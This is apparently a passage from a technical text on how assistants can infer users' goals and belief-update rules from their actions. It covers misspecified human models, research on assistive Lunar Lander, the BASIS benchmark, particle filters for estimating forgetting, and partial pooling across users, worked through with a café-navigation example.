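Every user model will be slightly wrong, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model leads to slightly wrong goals. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging result and one encouraging result about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They represent a goal as a list of numbers θ, such as how much someone values each destination. The inferred list $\tilde\theta$ is the one that makes the recorded actions most probable under the assumed model, and the error in the goal is the squared distance between $\tilde\theta$ and the true list θ*. The error in the human model is the KL divergence from the person's real behaviour to the predicted behaviour.

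The discouraging theorem covers problems with continuous actions, such as how hard to push a lever. For any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, there could be a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes, but whose goal the assistant infers with a squared error of more than half the largest error possible. This holds even if every recorded action is the one the person was most likely to take.

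The proof constructs such a person by adding narrow spikes of extra probability at exactly the recorded actions, and only when the person has one particular goal. The spikes are so narrow that the overall divergence stays tiny, but the data consist entirely of actions under the spikes. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since real people's biases don't line up with whichever actions someone recorded.

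The encouraging theorem gives an upper limit:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\big\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)$$

Here π* is the person's real behaviour, $\tilde\pi$ is the assumed model, and the average on the right is over the situations $s$ the person encounters. The theorem requires that the data identify a single best θ under the true model, which sets aside the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raise. It also requires that the logarithm of each action's probability curve downward in θ by at least $c$ under both the true and the assumed behaviour.

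With plenty of data, the assistant chooses $\tilde\theta$ because it fits the behaviour at least as well as θ* does. It can't fit better by more than the divergence, since that is how far θ* falls short of a perfect fit. Because of the curvature, the fit worsens quickly as θ moves away from $\tilde\theta$, so θ* can't be far from $\tilde\theta$.

The curvature condition rules out actions that become less preferred as a reward rises and then more preferred again. Hong and colleagues admit that ordinary problems can violate it. In their example on a three-by-three grid, moving up is the best action when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

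The limit on the squared error in θ grows linearly with the divergence, so cutting the divergence to a quarter only halves the guaranteed limit on the error. The limit can also be very loose. Hong and colleagues work out what it implies for someone with a mistaken idea of how their actions affect the world. For rewards of up to 4, five actions and a discount factor of 0.98, roughly the settings of their grid experiments, the formula multiplies the size of the mistake by 100,000 before the theorem is applied.

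A more serious limitation for assistants is that the theorem concerns errors in predicted behaviour, which can be large even when the error in the update rule is small. The α = 0.7 user's belief fell only a little short of her threshold, but she carried on to the lift when the phone expected her to take the stairs. At the café fork, where the real user ignored the message, the divergence between her and the phone's model of her is 1.44 if the phone assumes she knows the truth, 0.69 if it assumes Bayes' rule, and 0.17 if it assumes half-strength updating.

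The experiments are more reassuring than the constants, because in every case the error in the inferred goal rose smoothly with the error in the human model. In three small grid worlds, simulated people underestimated how often they would slip in an unintended direction, or cared too little about later rewards. In the game Lunar Lander, simulated pilots misjudged the power of the engines or had not finished learning to fly, and the assistant had to infer where they were trying to land.

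Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing a version of Lunar Lander and trained a network to imitate them. The players tended not to allow enough for gravity, and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers mixed more of the imitation into the assumed model, the inferred landing place became more accurate. This is good evidence that better models help, but the test was easy because the assumed model moved straight toward the correct one and the goal was a single number. A designer who corrects one bias and leaves another might not see such steady improvement.

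### Treating a biased person as a careless one

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared the damage from a person's bias with the damage from modelling that bias wrongly. They simulated people with known goals and with biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. The simulated problems were small enough that they could calculate exactly what an observer should infer.

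When the observer assumed that a biased person was noisily rational, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. One simulated person, who could plan only four steps ahead, walked to a small reward nearby because a larger one was beyond that range. The observer assumed that they had compared the two, so it concluded that the small reward was worth nearly as much to them as the large one. The café user's phone makes the same kind of error when it assumes that she has considered the closure.

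If the observer knew the bias, irrational behaviour was often more informative than rational behaviour. In a simulated driving task with four possible goals, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their goal, so the observer learned almost nothing about what they wanted. Drivers who planned three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, so their driving revealed more about their goals. The observer's log loss is lower when it gives the true goal a higher probability, and an observer that learned nothing would score 1.39. The observer scored 1.38 for the seven-step drivers and 0.69 for the three-step drivers.

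The observer did not need to know the bias exactly. Assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength, or a different kind of short-sightedness, often worked much better than assuming noisy rationality. This suggests that a designer should focus on the form of an update rule before its parameters. This is only an analogy, though, because Chan and colleagues' simulated people could always see the true state and had no beliefs about it to update.

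False beliefs also affect which options a person considers. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

Freedman and colleagues simulated this kind of mistake in four grid worlds and measured how much worse the robot performed than if it had known the person's real options. In most cases the mistake made no difference, because the robot's best plan was the same anyway. The average loss was 0.23 when the robot's list included everything the person considered plus a better option they had missed, as with the peanuts. When the person had also considered options that were not on the robot's list, the average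 loss was 2.06, and in one case the loss was 24.7. The best option the person saw could then be the worst on the robot's list, in which case the robot inferred the opposite of what they wanted.

Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that robots assume a longer list of options when in doubt. This makes the worst case less likely but doesn't help the peanut buyer, whose robot already had a longer list than the buyer did.

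### Language models as user models

An assistant built on a large language model may have no explicit user model, only whatever assumptions about people the language model picked up in training. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested these assumptions in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, using 9,831 choices between gambles for which they knew what people had chosen.

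When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting people's choices between gambles, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always picking the gamble that pays more on average. People's real choices correlated at only 0.48 with that strategy, and at 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. When asked to predict monkeys' choices instead, GPT-4o gave answers closer to what the people had done.

Liu and colleagues also gave the models 47 descriptions of someone's choice and asked what the person preferred. GPT-4o's answers had a correlation of 0.97 with those of human judges. But psychologists have found that people also overestimate how rational others are. Human raters who share a model's mistake are unlikely to correct it, and measuring agreement with human judges, as Evans and colleagues did, can't reveal it.

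All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. In a working paper for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave many language models experiments that psychologists and economists designed to reveal human biases. They found that advanced models often answer rationally when the task is about beliefs, but this finding concerns the models' own answers, not their predictions of users' answers. If a model uses its own answer to predict a user's, the gap that Liu and colleagues found may remain, though Bini and colleagues did not test this.

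### Carrying out a mistaken request

In *BASIS*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models act on what they can infer about a user's beliefs. In one example, a programmer sees a missing-module error and asks the assistant to reinstall the module. The module is already installed, but the program is running in a different environment, so the assistant can reinstall it as asked without fixing the error.

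The benchmark has 390 such cases, drawn from programming, education, cultural knowledge and personal preferences. A language model wrote the mistaken beliefs and requests, and human annotators rated their quality. The researchers first used separate calls to ask each model what the user believed and how to help. They then asked both questions in one call and told the model to base its help on the inferred belief and the user's background. The table gives average scores out of 100 across the four subjects.

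| Model | Identifying the belief, in a separate call | Helping, in a separate call | Helping, when told to use the inferred belief | The same, after ten turns of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 45.6 | 24.4 | 37.5 | 68.4 |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 45.9 | 32.6 | 37.9 | 69.4 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 55.9 | 42.3 | 47.5 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 44.5 | 19.6 | 31.2 | 62.1 |

The models scored higher on identifying the belief than on helping, but the two scores use different checklists, and even the best belief score was well short of full marks. The two middle columns are a better comparison because they use the same checklist and the same information about the case. Every model in the table helped more effectively when the researchers told it to use what it had inferred, so with a plain request it was not using everything it had inferred about the user.

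Extra thinking time doesn't explain the improvement. GPT-5.6-Sol scored only 26.0 when told to reason step by step with no mention of beliefs. Giving models the user's actual belief generally raised their scores, while giving them a belief from an unrelated case lowered them. However, telling a model to consider the user's beliefs also hints that those beliefs may be wrong, which an ordinary user would not do.

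In one case, a home cook was trying to dissolve sesame paste in boiling water as if it were a stock cube. One model accepted the plan and suggested egg yolk or cornstarch to hold the mixture together. Another explained that sesame paste shouldn't go in the pot and described how to prepare it. The first model treated the request as the goal, just as the phone at the fork treated a left turn as a wish to see the courtyard.

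Such requests appear to be common. Ruan and colleagues examined real conversations between programmers and coding assistants and judged about 47% of the instructions to be incomplete or incorrect for the task. The assistants noticed the problem and adapted to it in only 19.1% of those cases. Some of these instructions only left out a preference, so not all of them came from false beliefs.

But correcting every false belief would be a nuisance. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) argue in *MindHelper* that a household robot should step in only when a false belief is getting in someone's way. In their example, a man is wrong about where an apple is. The robot says nothing until he looks for the apple and fails to find it, then fetches it from the refrigerator. Their system stepped in correctly in 36.6% of cases and completed the task in 14.4%. When the researchers queried vision-language models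 directly, the models reached at most about 12% and 4%. In the café example, the phone should mention the closure if the user wants coffee and keep quiet if she is heading for the courtyard, so it would need to have already identified the goal it was trying to infer.

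## Estimating one person's update rule from their actions

An assistant that knows how a user updates her beliefs can infer her goal from her actions. If it knows her goal instead, it can use her actions to infer her update rule. For example, if she wants to reach a café but walks past its door, she probably did not believe she was there, so her walk is evidence about how the last message changed her beliefs.

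### The probability of an action

The assistant can't see beliefs, so it has to work out how probable each action would be under each candidate rule θ. It replays the earlier messages and actions through the rule to get the belief the user would have had. It then takes the user's policy π, which gives the probability of each action in each state, and averages over that belief:

$$P(a_t\mid\tilde o_{0:t},a_{0:t-1};\theta)=\sum_s \pi(a_t\mid s)\,b_\theta(s\mid\tilde o_{0:t},a_{0:t-1})$$

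A full record of a walk also contains the messages and the user's movements. Given everything that came before, these are equally probable whichever rule she follows, so they drop out of the comparison and only the action probabilities matter. Reddy and colleagues multiply these together and choose the rule that makes the product largest, or equivalently the sum of logarithms:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_{\theta}\sum_{\tau\in D}\sum_t \log P(a_t\mid\tilde o_{0:t},a_{0:t-1};\theta)$$

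Here τ is one attempt at a task and $D$ is the set of recorded attempts. Choosing the rule that makes the recorded actions most probable is called *maximum-likelihood* estimation. If there are only a few candidate rules, the assistant can score each one. If the rule has many adjustable numbers, the assistant uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the numbers slightly to make the recorded actions more probable.

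### Three visits to the café

Suppose a user wants to reach a café between a lift and a staircase. She should walk on at the lift, turn right at the café and turn back at the stairs. In each place she takes the correct action with probability 0.8 and each of the other two with probability 0.1.

She starts with a belief of 0.6 in the lift and 0.2 in each of the other places. Her phone says "fountain", which its detector reports with probability 0.85 at the café and 0.1 elsewhere. The phone considers two rules:

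| | Bayes' rule | Half the Bayesian change |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in lift | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Belief in café | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Belief in stairs | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Chance she walks on | 0.268 | 0.394 |
| Chance she turns right | 0.576 | 0.408 |
| Chance she turns back | 0.156 | 0.198 |

On three visits that begin this way, she walks on during the first and third and turns right during the second. The probability of these actions is 0.268 × 0.576 × 0.268 = 0.041 under Bayes' rule and 0.394 × 0.408 × 0.394 = 0.063 under the half-strength rule. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the half-strength rule, but a phone that began with even odds between the two rules should assign it a probability of only 0.60.

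If α can take any value from 0 to 1, the best fit is 0.21, which gives the user's actions a probability of 0.068. A user who ignored the message altogether (α = 0) would have produced the same actions with probability 0.065. Maximum likelihood returns only the best-fitting value and doesn't show how well the others fit. An assistant that keeps a probability for every candidate value avoids this false precision.

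### When the assumed policy is wrong

The averaging formula treats the user as if she picked a place at random, in proportion to her beliefs, and then acted as though she were sure of it. Many people would instead act on the most likely place. The café is the most likely place under both rules in the table, so such a user turns right with probability 0.8 whichever rule she follows, and the rule can't be inferred from her actions.

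The phone would not detect the problem. If she changes her beliefs half as much as Bayes' rule requires but always acts on the place she thinks most likely, the value of α that best fits her actions is 1.67, so the phone would model her as overreacting to evidence when she actually underreacts.

The formula also works poorly for people who seek information. In the 2D navigation study, participants could stay where they were and wait for another message. Waiting is pointless for anyone who knows where they are, so under a policy computed for known states it can only be a mistake, even though it is good evidence that someone is lost. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by using a policy that depends on the whole belief, but this requires computing a separate policy for each candidate rule.

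The estimate of α can be wrong even when the assumed policy has the right form, if its slip rate is wrong. Suppose the user follows Bayes' rule but does the right thing in each place with probability 0.6, not the assumed 0.8. With enough visits, the phone would estimate her α at about 0.72, because her extra slips look like slow updating. A designer could estimate the slip rate separately by watching what she does when it is clear what she believes, for example just after someone has told her she is at the café door.

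Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025) show in *Who is More Bayesian* that the assumed source of error can change the conclusion about real people. They refitted the choices of 221 of El-Gamal and Grether's students to estimate the weights on the new evidence and on the starting odds, which correspond to the exponents $c$ and $d$ in Grether's rule. When they assumed that the students formed a definite belief and then chose a cage somewhat randomly, the weights were 2.38 on the evidence and 1.86 on the starting odds, which suggests that the students relied too much on the evidence relative to the starting odds. When they assumed that the randomness came from errors in calculating the belief, the weights were 1.05 and 0.97, and a test could not reject Bayes' rule (p = .13). The first model fitted the choices better, but a researcher who had not compared the two could have reported either result.

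### Why the task has to be known

The policy depends on what the user is trying to do, since someone who walks past the café may be heading for the stairs. In ASE, users therefore report their task after each attempt. The report could be a destination or a full reward function, and ASE uses it to compute a near-optimal policy.

Such answers can be wrong. A user who set out for the café but settled for a coffee machine may still answer "the café". The phone would then attribute her detour to a strange belief about where she was.

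*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) tries to do without the answers by inferring a person's rewards together with their assumptions about how the task works. The method first trains a family of simulated agents, each of which acts optimally for its own rewards and assumptions, and then finds the one that best explains the recorded behaviour. It recovered the right values for a simulated agent. But the method relies heavily on the requirement that people act optimally given their assumptions, which is one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say no amount of behaviour can justify.

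### How people think the controls work

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) applied an earlier version of the idea to people who can see the state but misjudge what their own actions will do. This misjudgment is an error in the filter's prediction step.

Their method looks for imagined physics under which a person's actions would have been nearly the best available. It assumes that people choose action $a$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, where

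$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T_\phi(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

$T_\phi$ is the physics the person imagines, $R$ is the known reward, γ discounts later rewards, and $V(s')$ measures how good the next state is. The method adjusts $T_\phi$ to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, while keeping $Q$ consistent with $T_\phi$.

Estimating the physics a person imagines requires observing them on more than one task. If they always head for the same target, anything they do would fit an imagined physics in which every button leads straight to that target. With several targets, the same physics has to explain trips to all of them. Reddy and colleagues tried a second restriction, which assumes that people can only imagine results that some real action could produce.

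One test of the method used simulated users in a seven-by-seven grid whose buttons did not do what the users thought. The method inferred their beliefs about the buttons more accurately as the number of targets increased. Another simulated user moved an object as if inertia did not exist, and the method correctly inferred that belief.

The next step was to use these beliefs to infer the users' intentions on new tasks. In the grid, a standard method that assumed the users understood the buttons failed to learn their goals. Learning the goals and the beliefs about the buttons together worked better than chance, but much worse than learning the beliefs first, from tasks with known goals.

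Twelve people then played a version of the spacecraft game Lunar Lander in which they had to land between two flags. The flags could be in any of nine places, which gave nine tasks. Everyone played 45 attempts with assistance and 45 without, and the researchers varied which came first. They considered 100 random settings of the game's physics and found that its speed mattered most. The players' actions made more sense for a game slower than the real one.

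The assistant used this finding to correct the controls. When a player pressed a button, it computed where the player expected the craft to go and carried out the action that would actually bring the craft closest to there. This did not require the flags' positions. Players landed successfully more often (F(1, 11) = 109.58, p < .0001) and crashed less often (F(1, 11) = 126.33, p < .0001). On a seven-point scale, agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

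Practice can't explain these results, because the order varied. It is less clear that the players believed the game was slower. Someone who understands the physics but reacts late might press the same buttons. The assistance also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which could help almost anyone. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people might know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort.

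The study also provides little evidence about differences between people. Some participants played with assistance first, so the assistant had to learn from earlier participants' unassisted play. When the researchers later fitted a model to each person's own play, they got the same model, which suggests that the players shared a bias.

### A tilt curve for each player

Reddy and colleagues returned to Lunar Lander in 2020, and this time fitted a separate user model to each player. The assistant, which could rotate only the tilt indicator, assumed that a player sees

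$$\text{perceived tilt}=-\pi+2\pi\,\sigma(\theta_0+\theta_1\times\text{shown tilt})$$

with angles in radians and $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, an S-shaped curve. $\theta_0$ moves the angle that the player perceives as level, and $\theta_1$ sets how strongly the player responds to tilt. A player with $\theta_0=0$ and $\theta_1=0.5$ perceives small tilts at about 79% of their size. To make this player perceive 10 degrees, the assistant runs the curve backwards and shows 12.7.

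The assistant learned each player's two numbers from ten unassisted attempts, each lasting up to ten seconds, and five assisted ones, during which it kept refitting the curve. Plots of the fitted curves show differences between players. The assistant usually exaggerated the tilt. The unassisted attempts always came first because they supplied training data, so the reduction in tilt (F(1, 11) = 6.30) may partly reflect practice.

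The weak point is the policy, which Reddy and colleagues wrote by hand. In it, the player fires whichever thruster pushes the craft back from the way it seems to lean. Taken literally, this policy depends only on the direction of the perceived tilt, so the player's actions would reveal the angle at which they switch thrusters, $-\theta_0/\theta_1$, but not how much they underestimate a tilt. Estimating that requires a softer policy, in which players respond more reliably to tilts that look larger, and the amount of exaggeration will depend on how soft the policy is.

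A player who sees small tilts accurately but doesn't bother to correct them would look the same as one who underestimates them. An exaggerated indicator would make either player fire earlier. The improvement therefore shows that the fitted curves were useful, but it is weak evidence about what the players saw. The difference may not matter for an assistant that only adjusts this indicator, but it would if the designer reused the curves in another game, where the same player might care more about small tilts.

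### A neural network as the user model

A curve with two parameters can describe only the kind of error its designer had in mind. The 2018 method had a similar limit. In continuous tasks, it used at most seven parameters to describe the physics a person imagined, and its designers expected that using more would require stronger restrictions on the beliefs it could attribute to people.

Reddy and colleagues tested a much more flexible user model on the simulated digit reader whose rule differed from the one the assistant assumed. The reader was a network that used 32 numbers to summarise the rows it had seen, then guessed the digit from those numbers. The user model was also a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step, and had 32 hidden units. It learned from the reader's guesses, and the researchers varied its number of training episodes.

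The assistant with the learned model outperformed the one with the wrong fixed rule only after enough training episodes. Each participant in the human study labelled just 25 digits, so one person may never supply enough data.

The method may also work less well with a human reader. The user model and the simulated reader were the same kind of network and summarised the rows in the same number of values, a much closer match than a designer could expect with a person. The assistant also had to learn the reader's policy from the same guesses. If the user model stored its 32 numbers in a different order, the learned policy could adjust and predict exactly the same guesses. The experiment can therefore show that the model improves the assistant's help, but not that its numbers match the reader's.

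### Estimating how quickly someone forgets

Zhu and colleagues estimate a rule with one unknown number, the chance θ that a person forgets each sighting at each step. This is difficult because the person's actions depend on what they remember now, which the assistant can't see either.

Their solution is a *nested particle filter*, which represents the possibilities with a limited set of weighted guesses, called particles. Each outer particle is one candidate forgetting rate and has its own set of inner particles, each a possible version of what a person with that rate currently remembers.

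When the person acts, the filter does the following:

1. It lets each inner particle forget at random, at the rate of its outer particle, and adds the newest observation.
2. It calculates the belief that someone with those memories would have.
3. It multiplies the inner particle's weight by the probability that someone with this belief would take the action the person actually took.
4. It multiplies each outer particle's weight by the total weight of its inner particles, and rescales all the weights.

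In symbols, the weight updates are

$$w^{(i,j)}\leftarrow w^{(i,j)}\,\pi(a\mid\tilde b^{(i,j)};\theta^i),\qquad w^i\leftarrow\frac{w^i\sum_j w^{(i,j)}}{\sum_{k}w^{k}\sum_j w^{(k,j)}}$$

where $i$ labels the forgetting rates, $j$ labels the versions of memory and $\tilde b$ is the belief those memories produce.

Suppose a phone told a user some time ago which way to turn for the café, and she now turns the wrong way. The phone's model has two hypotheses about how likely people like her are to have forgotten such a message by now, one with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.7. Each hypothesis has ten inner particles. Someone who remembers the message turns the wrong way with probability 0.1, and someone who has forgotten it does so with probability 0.5.

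| Candidate | Particles that remember | Particles that have forgotten | Chance of a wrong turn | New weight of candidate | New chance that she has forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 7 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.92 |

One wrong turn has raised the weight of the more forgetful candidate from 0.5 to 0.73, and the overall probability that she has forgotten this message from 0.40 to 0.77. The phone can use the second estimate immediately by repeating the message.

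Zhu and colleagues tested the filter in the maze where an agent has to remember an object and take the matching turn. They considered eleven forgetting rates, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and trained a policy for each in advance. They then simulated users with each rate for 100 steps, which covered several trips through the maze.

The final estimate differed from the true rate by only 0.0087 on average. The error had fallen by 90% from its first-step level after 45 steps and by 95% after 78. Most of the improvement came in the first two or three trips. In one run with a true rate of 0.4, the estimate shifted between 0.4 and 0.6 because both rates can lead to similar actions. When the simulated users acted very randomly, the estimates improved more slowly and ended up less accurate.

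They also trained an assistant to use these estimates. It could remind the user of the object for a small penalty or suggest a move for a larger one. It rarely interrupted users with rates of 0.3 or below and gave both kinds of hint to moderately forgetful users. At 0.9 and above, it relied more on suggested moves because users would forget a reminder almost at once. The simulated users always believed a reminder and accepted a suggested move whenever they were unsure enough, but real users may not do either.

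### Recovering a number is not the same as finding the right rule

The maze result is an example of *parameter recovery*, in which researchers simulate data from a model and check whether fitting the model returns the parameter values they used. *A drift-diffusion model of temporal generalization outperforms existing models* describes this as a test of fitting under ideal conditions. According to *A tutorial on fitting joint models of M/EEG and behavior*, the test shows that the estimates are self-consistent, whether or not the model reflects reality.

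Conditions in the maze were close to ideal. Every simulated user forgot exactly as the filter's memory model assumed, at one of the filter's eleven candidate rates, and followed one of its stored policies. The filter also had a correct model of the maze. The error of 0.0087 shows that a user's actions contain enough information to estimate the forgetting rate under these conditions. The test did not include users whose memory works differently, such as someone who remembers seeing an object but confuses it with another. For such a user, the filter could still assign high probability to one of its eleven rates, as can happen whenever the true hypothesis is missing from the set. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their memory model is probably too simple for realistic users.

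A stricter test is *model recovery*, which checks whether the method correctly identifies the kind of model that produced the data. *Bayesian Workflow for Generative Modeling in Computational Psychiatry* reports such a test with seven models, all of which the method identified well above chance. A designer could run the same test on simulated linear updaters, forgetful users and users who ignore some messages. It would be wise to also simulate users who follow none of the candidate rules, to see whether the assistant's help becomes useless or harmful.

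### When different rules lead to the same choices

A rule is *identifiable* if enough data would distinguish it from the other candidate rules. Actions can do this only where the rules predict different choices. Mu and colleagues use the experiment with two cages to show how easily actions can fail to distinguish between rules. If people always choose the cage they consider more likely, their choices show only whether their belief is above or below one half. A student whose beliefs stayed close to one half, but always on the same side as a perfect Bayesian's, would make the same choices as the Bayesian.

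Some randomness in people's choices helps in principle, because they should hesitate more when they are less sure. Mu and colleagues prove that this randomness makes beliefs identifiable if the starting odds include values close enough to 0 and 1. In practice, people with very different beliefs can still make almost the same choices. Mu and colleagues compare two imaginary people whose weights on the evidence and the starting odds, and whose randomness, differ by a factor of 100. When Bayes' rule gives cage A a probability of 0.9, the first person gives it 0.85 and the second 0.504. The second person's choices are also much less random, so the first chooses cage A 97% of the time and the second 99%.

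The same problem affects the phone. "Fountain" raises the belief in the café of the user who starts at 0.2 to 0.44 under the linear rule with α = 0.5, and to 0.42 under Grether's rule with half the normal weight on new evidence. Suppose she turns right with probability 0.9 at the café and 0.1 elsewhere. Her chance of turning right is then 0.452 under the linear rule and 0.437 under Grether's. The phone would need about 6,800 such decisions before the evidence typically favoured the correct rule by 20 to 1.

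With a conclusive message, about ten observations would be enough. The message would make a follower of Grether's rule certain that she is at the café, but would raise a linear updater's belief only to 0.6. The first would then turn right with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.58. What the phone shows her therefore matters far more than how long it records her actions, and an assistant could choose some messages partly for what they reveal about her.

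Researchers can design experiments to tell similar update rules apart. Albertazzi and colleagues compared a Bayesian rule with one that resets beliefs to one half after neutral evidence. Both rules treat informative clues the same way, so only neutral clues could separate them. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* used 27 scenarios per participant because different rules often predicted similar answers. In one scenario, a Bayesian should report 0.488 and someone who adopts the best-fitting model should report 0.292. But if the second person slightly misjudged which model fits best, they would report 0.737 instead, so a single answer can be misleading.

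People with different update rules can act similarly, and the differences can matter later. In *Explaining by Imitating*, Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues (2023) simulated a doctor who thinks a test misses fewer cases of a disease than it really does. After two negative results she is about 90% sure that the patient is healthy, and stops testing. Their method estimated her update rule and her policy together and recovered the 90% threshold. A method that assumed she knew the test's true accuracy reproduced much the same behaviour, but gave a threshold of about 70%.

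An assistant that planned to tell the doctor the test's true accuracy would need to know which explanation of her behaviour is right, because a doctor who wants to be 90% sure would then order more tests, while one who is satisfied with 70% would carry on as before. Hüyük and colleagues also applied their method to the records of 1,737 patients in a study of Alzheimer's disease, where nobody could check the doctors' beliefs. They say the method describes how someone is effectively behaving, and they do not claim that it identifies the person's real intentions.

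Making the hypothesis space as large as possible would not solve the problem. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025) proves that essentially any update rule can be written as Bayes' rule if the assumed connection between messages and states is unrestricted. The assistant could then explain any belief after any message, so it would learn nothing about how the user will react to a new one.

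Richer choices can narrow down which update rule a person is using. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) reviews a result about people whose bets before and after each message are consistent with each other. They behave like Bayesians with some personal view of how the messages arise, and each person's bets identify that view uniquely. A phone user walking to get coffee makes only a few left or right turns, which reveal less than bets on her location would, because many of them would be the same under every candidate rule.

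## Pooling data when each person supplies little

When one user's actions reveal too little about her update rule, an assistant can also use data from other people, which researchers call *pooling*. How well pooling works depends on how similar their update rules are to hers.

Reddy and colleagues pooled data in their 2D navigation study, where the assistant had to learn θ, the weight participants gave to objects missing from their map. Each participant completed only ten runs before the trained assistant took over, and many of the messages from those runs named plants and other common objects, which reveal little about θ. The researchers therefore fitted θ for participant k to the combined data from the first k participants, so the data grew from ten runs for the first participant to 120 for the twelfth.

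They pooled participants' data because each person's data were too noisy to give an accurate model, and because the true model did not vary between participants. The researchers had ensured this by leaving the same objects off everyone's map. Visitors to a real building differ in how well they know it. Some have worked there for years, some know only the ground floor, and some have never been inside.

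Reddy and colleagues fitted a separate tilt curve to each player of the spacecraft game, and the curves differed. This does not prove that the players differed, because separate fits to noisy data would vary even if everyone had the same bias. Riedl and Weidmann (2026) provide better evidence in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, where they reanalyse an earlier experiment on AI advice. They estimated how much each person's accuracy depended on whether the advice was right, and separated real differences between people from chance. People varied in this deference to the AI, in some tasks by nearly as much as they varied in their own judgement (the standard deviations, in log-odds, were 0.45 to 0.73 for deference and 0.73 to 0.90 for judgement). The data are final answers, not beliefs, but deferring to advice is close to updating strongly on it.

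### How much weight to give one person's data

With *no pooling*, the assistant estimates each person's update rule from that person's data alone. With *complete pooling*, it fits one rule to everyone's data and uses it for every user, as in the navigation study. *Partial pooling* moves each person's estimate toward the average, and moves it further when the person has supplied less data.

Suppose people's update strengths vary around a mean μ with standard deviation τ. The assistant has $n$ noisy readings of one person's α, each with standard deviation σ, and their average is $\bar y$. The partially pooled estimate is

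$$\hat\alpha=w\,\bar y+(1-w)\,\mu$$

The error in this estimate has two sources. The noise in $\bar y$ contributes in proportion to $w$, and the person's distance from the mean contributes in proportion to $1-w$. The two are independent, so the expected squared error is

$$w^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+(1-w)^2\,\tau^2$$

Setting $w=1$ gives no pooling, with an error of $\sigma^2/n$. Setting $w=0$ gives complete pooling, with an error of $\tau^2$. The error is smallest where its derivative is zero, which happens when $w\sigma^2/n=(1-w)\tau^2$, or

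$$w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n}$$

The table shows the result for τ = 0.15 and σ = 0.6.

| Readings per person | Weight on own data | Error, no pooling | Error, complete pooling | Error, partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.072 | 0.0225 | 0.017 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 | 0.011 |
| 50 | 0.76 | 0.0072 | 0.0225 | 0.0055 |

With five readings, complete pooling, which treats everyone as average, gives less than a third of the error of relying on each person's own data. It loses this advantage at 16 readings, because its error stays the same however much data a person supplies, while the error from relying on each person's own data falls. Partial pooling has the smallest error in every row.

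For example, suppose the mean is 0.5 and a new user's readings average 1.1. After five readings, the assistant should estimate her α at 0.64. After fifty readings with the same average, it should estimate 0.95.

An assistant can't measure α directly because it sees only the user's actions. It can still pool partially by applying Bayes' rule to the possible update rules, using the distribution of rules in the pool as the starting probabilities. If that distribution and the noise are both normal, the result is exactly the weighted average above.

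An action usually gives much less information than a reading with σ = 0.6. In the corridor, a linear updater who hears "fountain" turns right with probability 0.42 + 0.36α. A reading of α from one such choice has a standard deviation of about 1.4. If τ is still 0.15, a user would have to make about 80 of these choices before her own data became a better guide than the average.

### How many people the pool needs

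To calculate the weight, a designer has to know how much people really differ. The spread of the individual estimates overstates this because it includes noise. With five readings each, the variance of the estimates in the example is τ² + σ²/5 = 0.0945, and about three quarters of that is noise, which the designer has to subtract to find τ².

This subtraction is unreliable when the pool is small. With 12 people, the standard error of the observed variance is about 0.040, nearly twice the true τ² of 0.0225, so the designer often could not tell whether people differ at all. The designer would need about 140 people to bring the standard error down to half of τ².

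Riedl and Weidmann's main analysis had a much larger pool, 667 people, but each person answered only three questions alone. Everyone then answered nine more with help from GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. The questions came from a set of 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. In the researchers' model, the probability of a correct answer depends on the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. The model partially pools its estimates across both people and questions.

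The standard deviation of solo ability between people was 0.85, and the typical error in one person's estimate was 0.91, so three answers gave very little information about any individual. In the simple calculation above, the error after partial pooling cannot exceed the spread between people, because guessing the average would do at least as well. The reported error is larger than the spread, presumably because it also includes uncertainty about other things, such as how hard the questions were. In another version of the model, the spread is 1.18, but an error of 0.91 would still be about three quarters of that.

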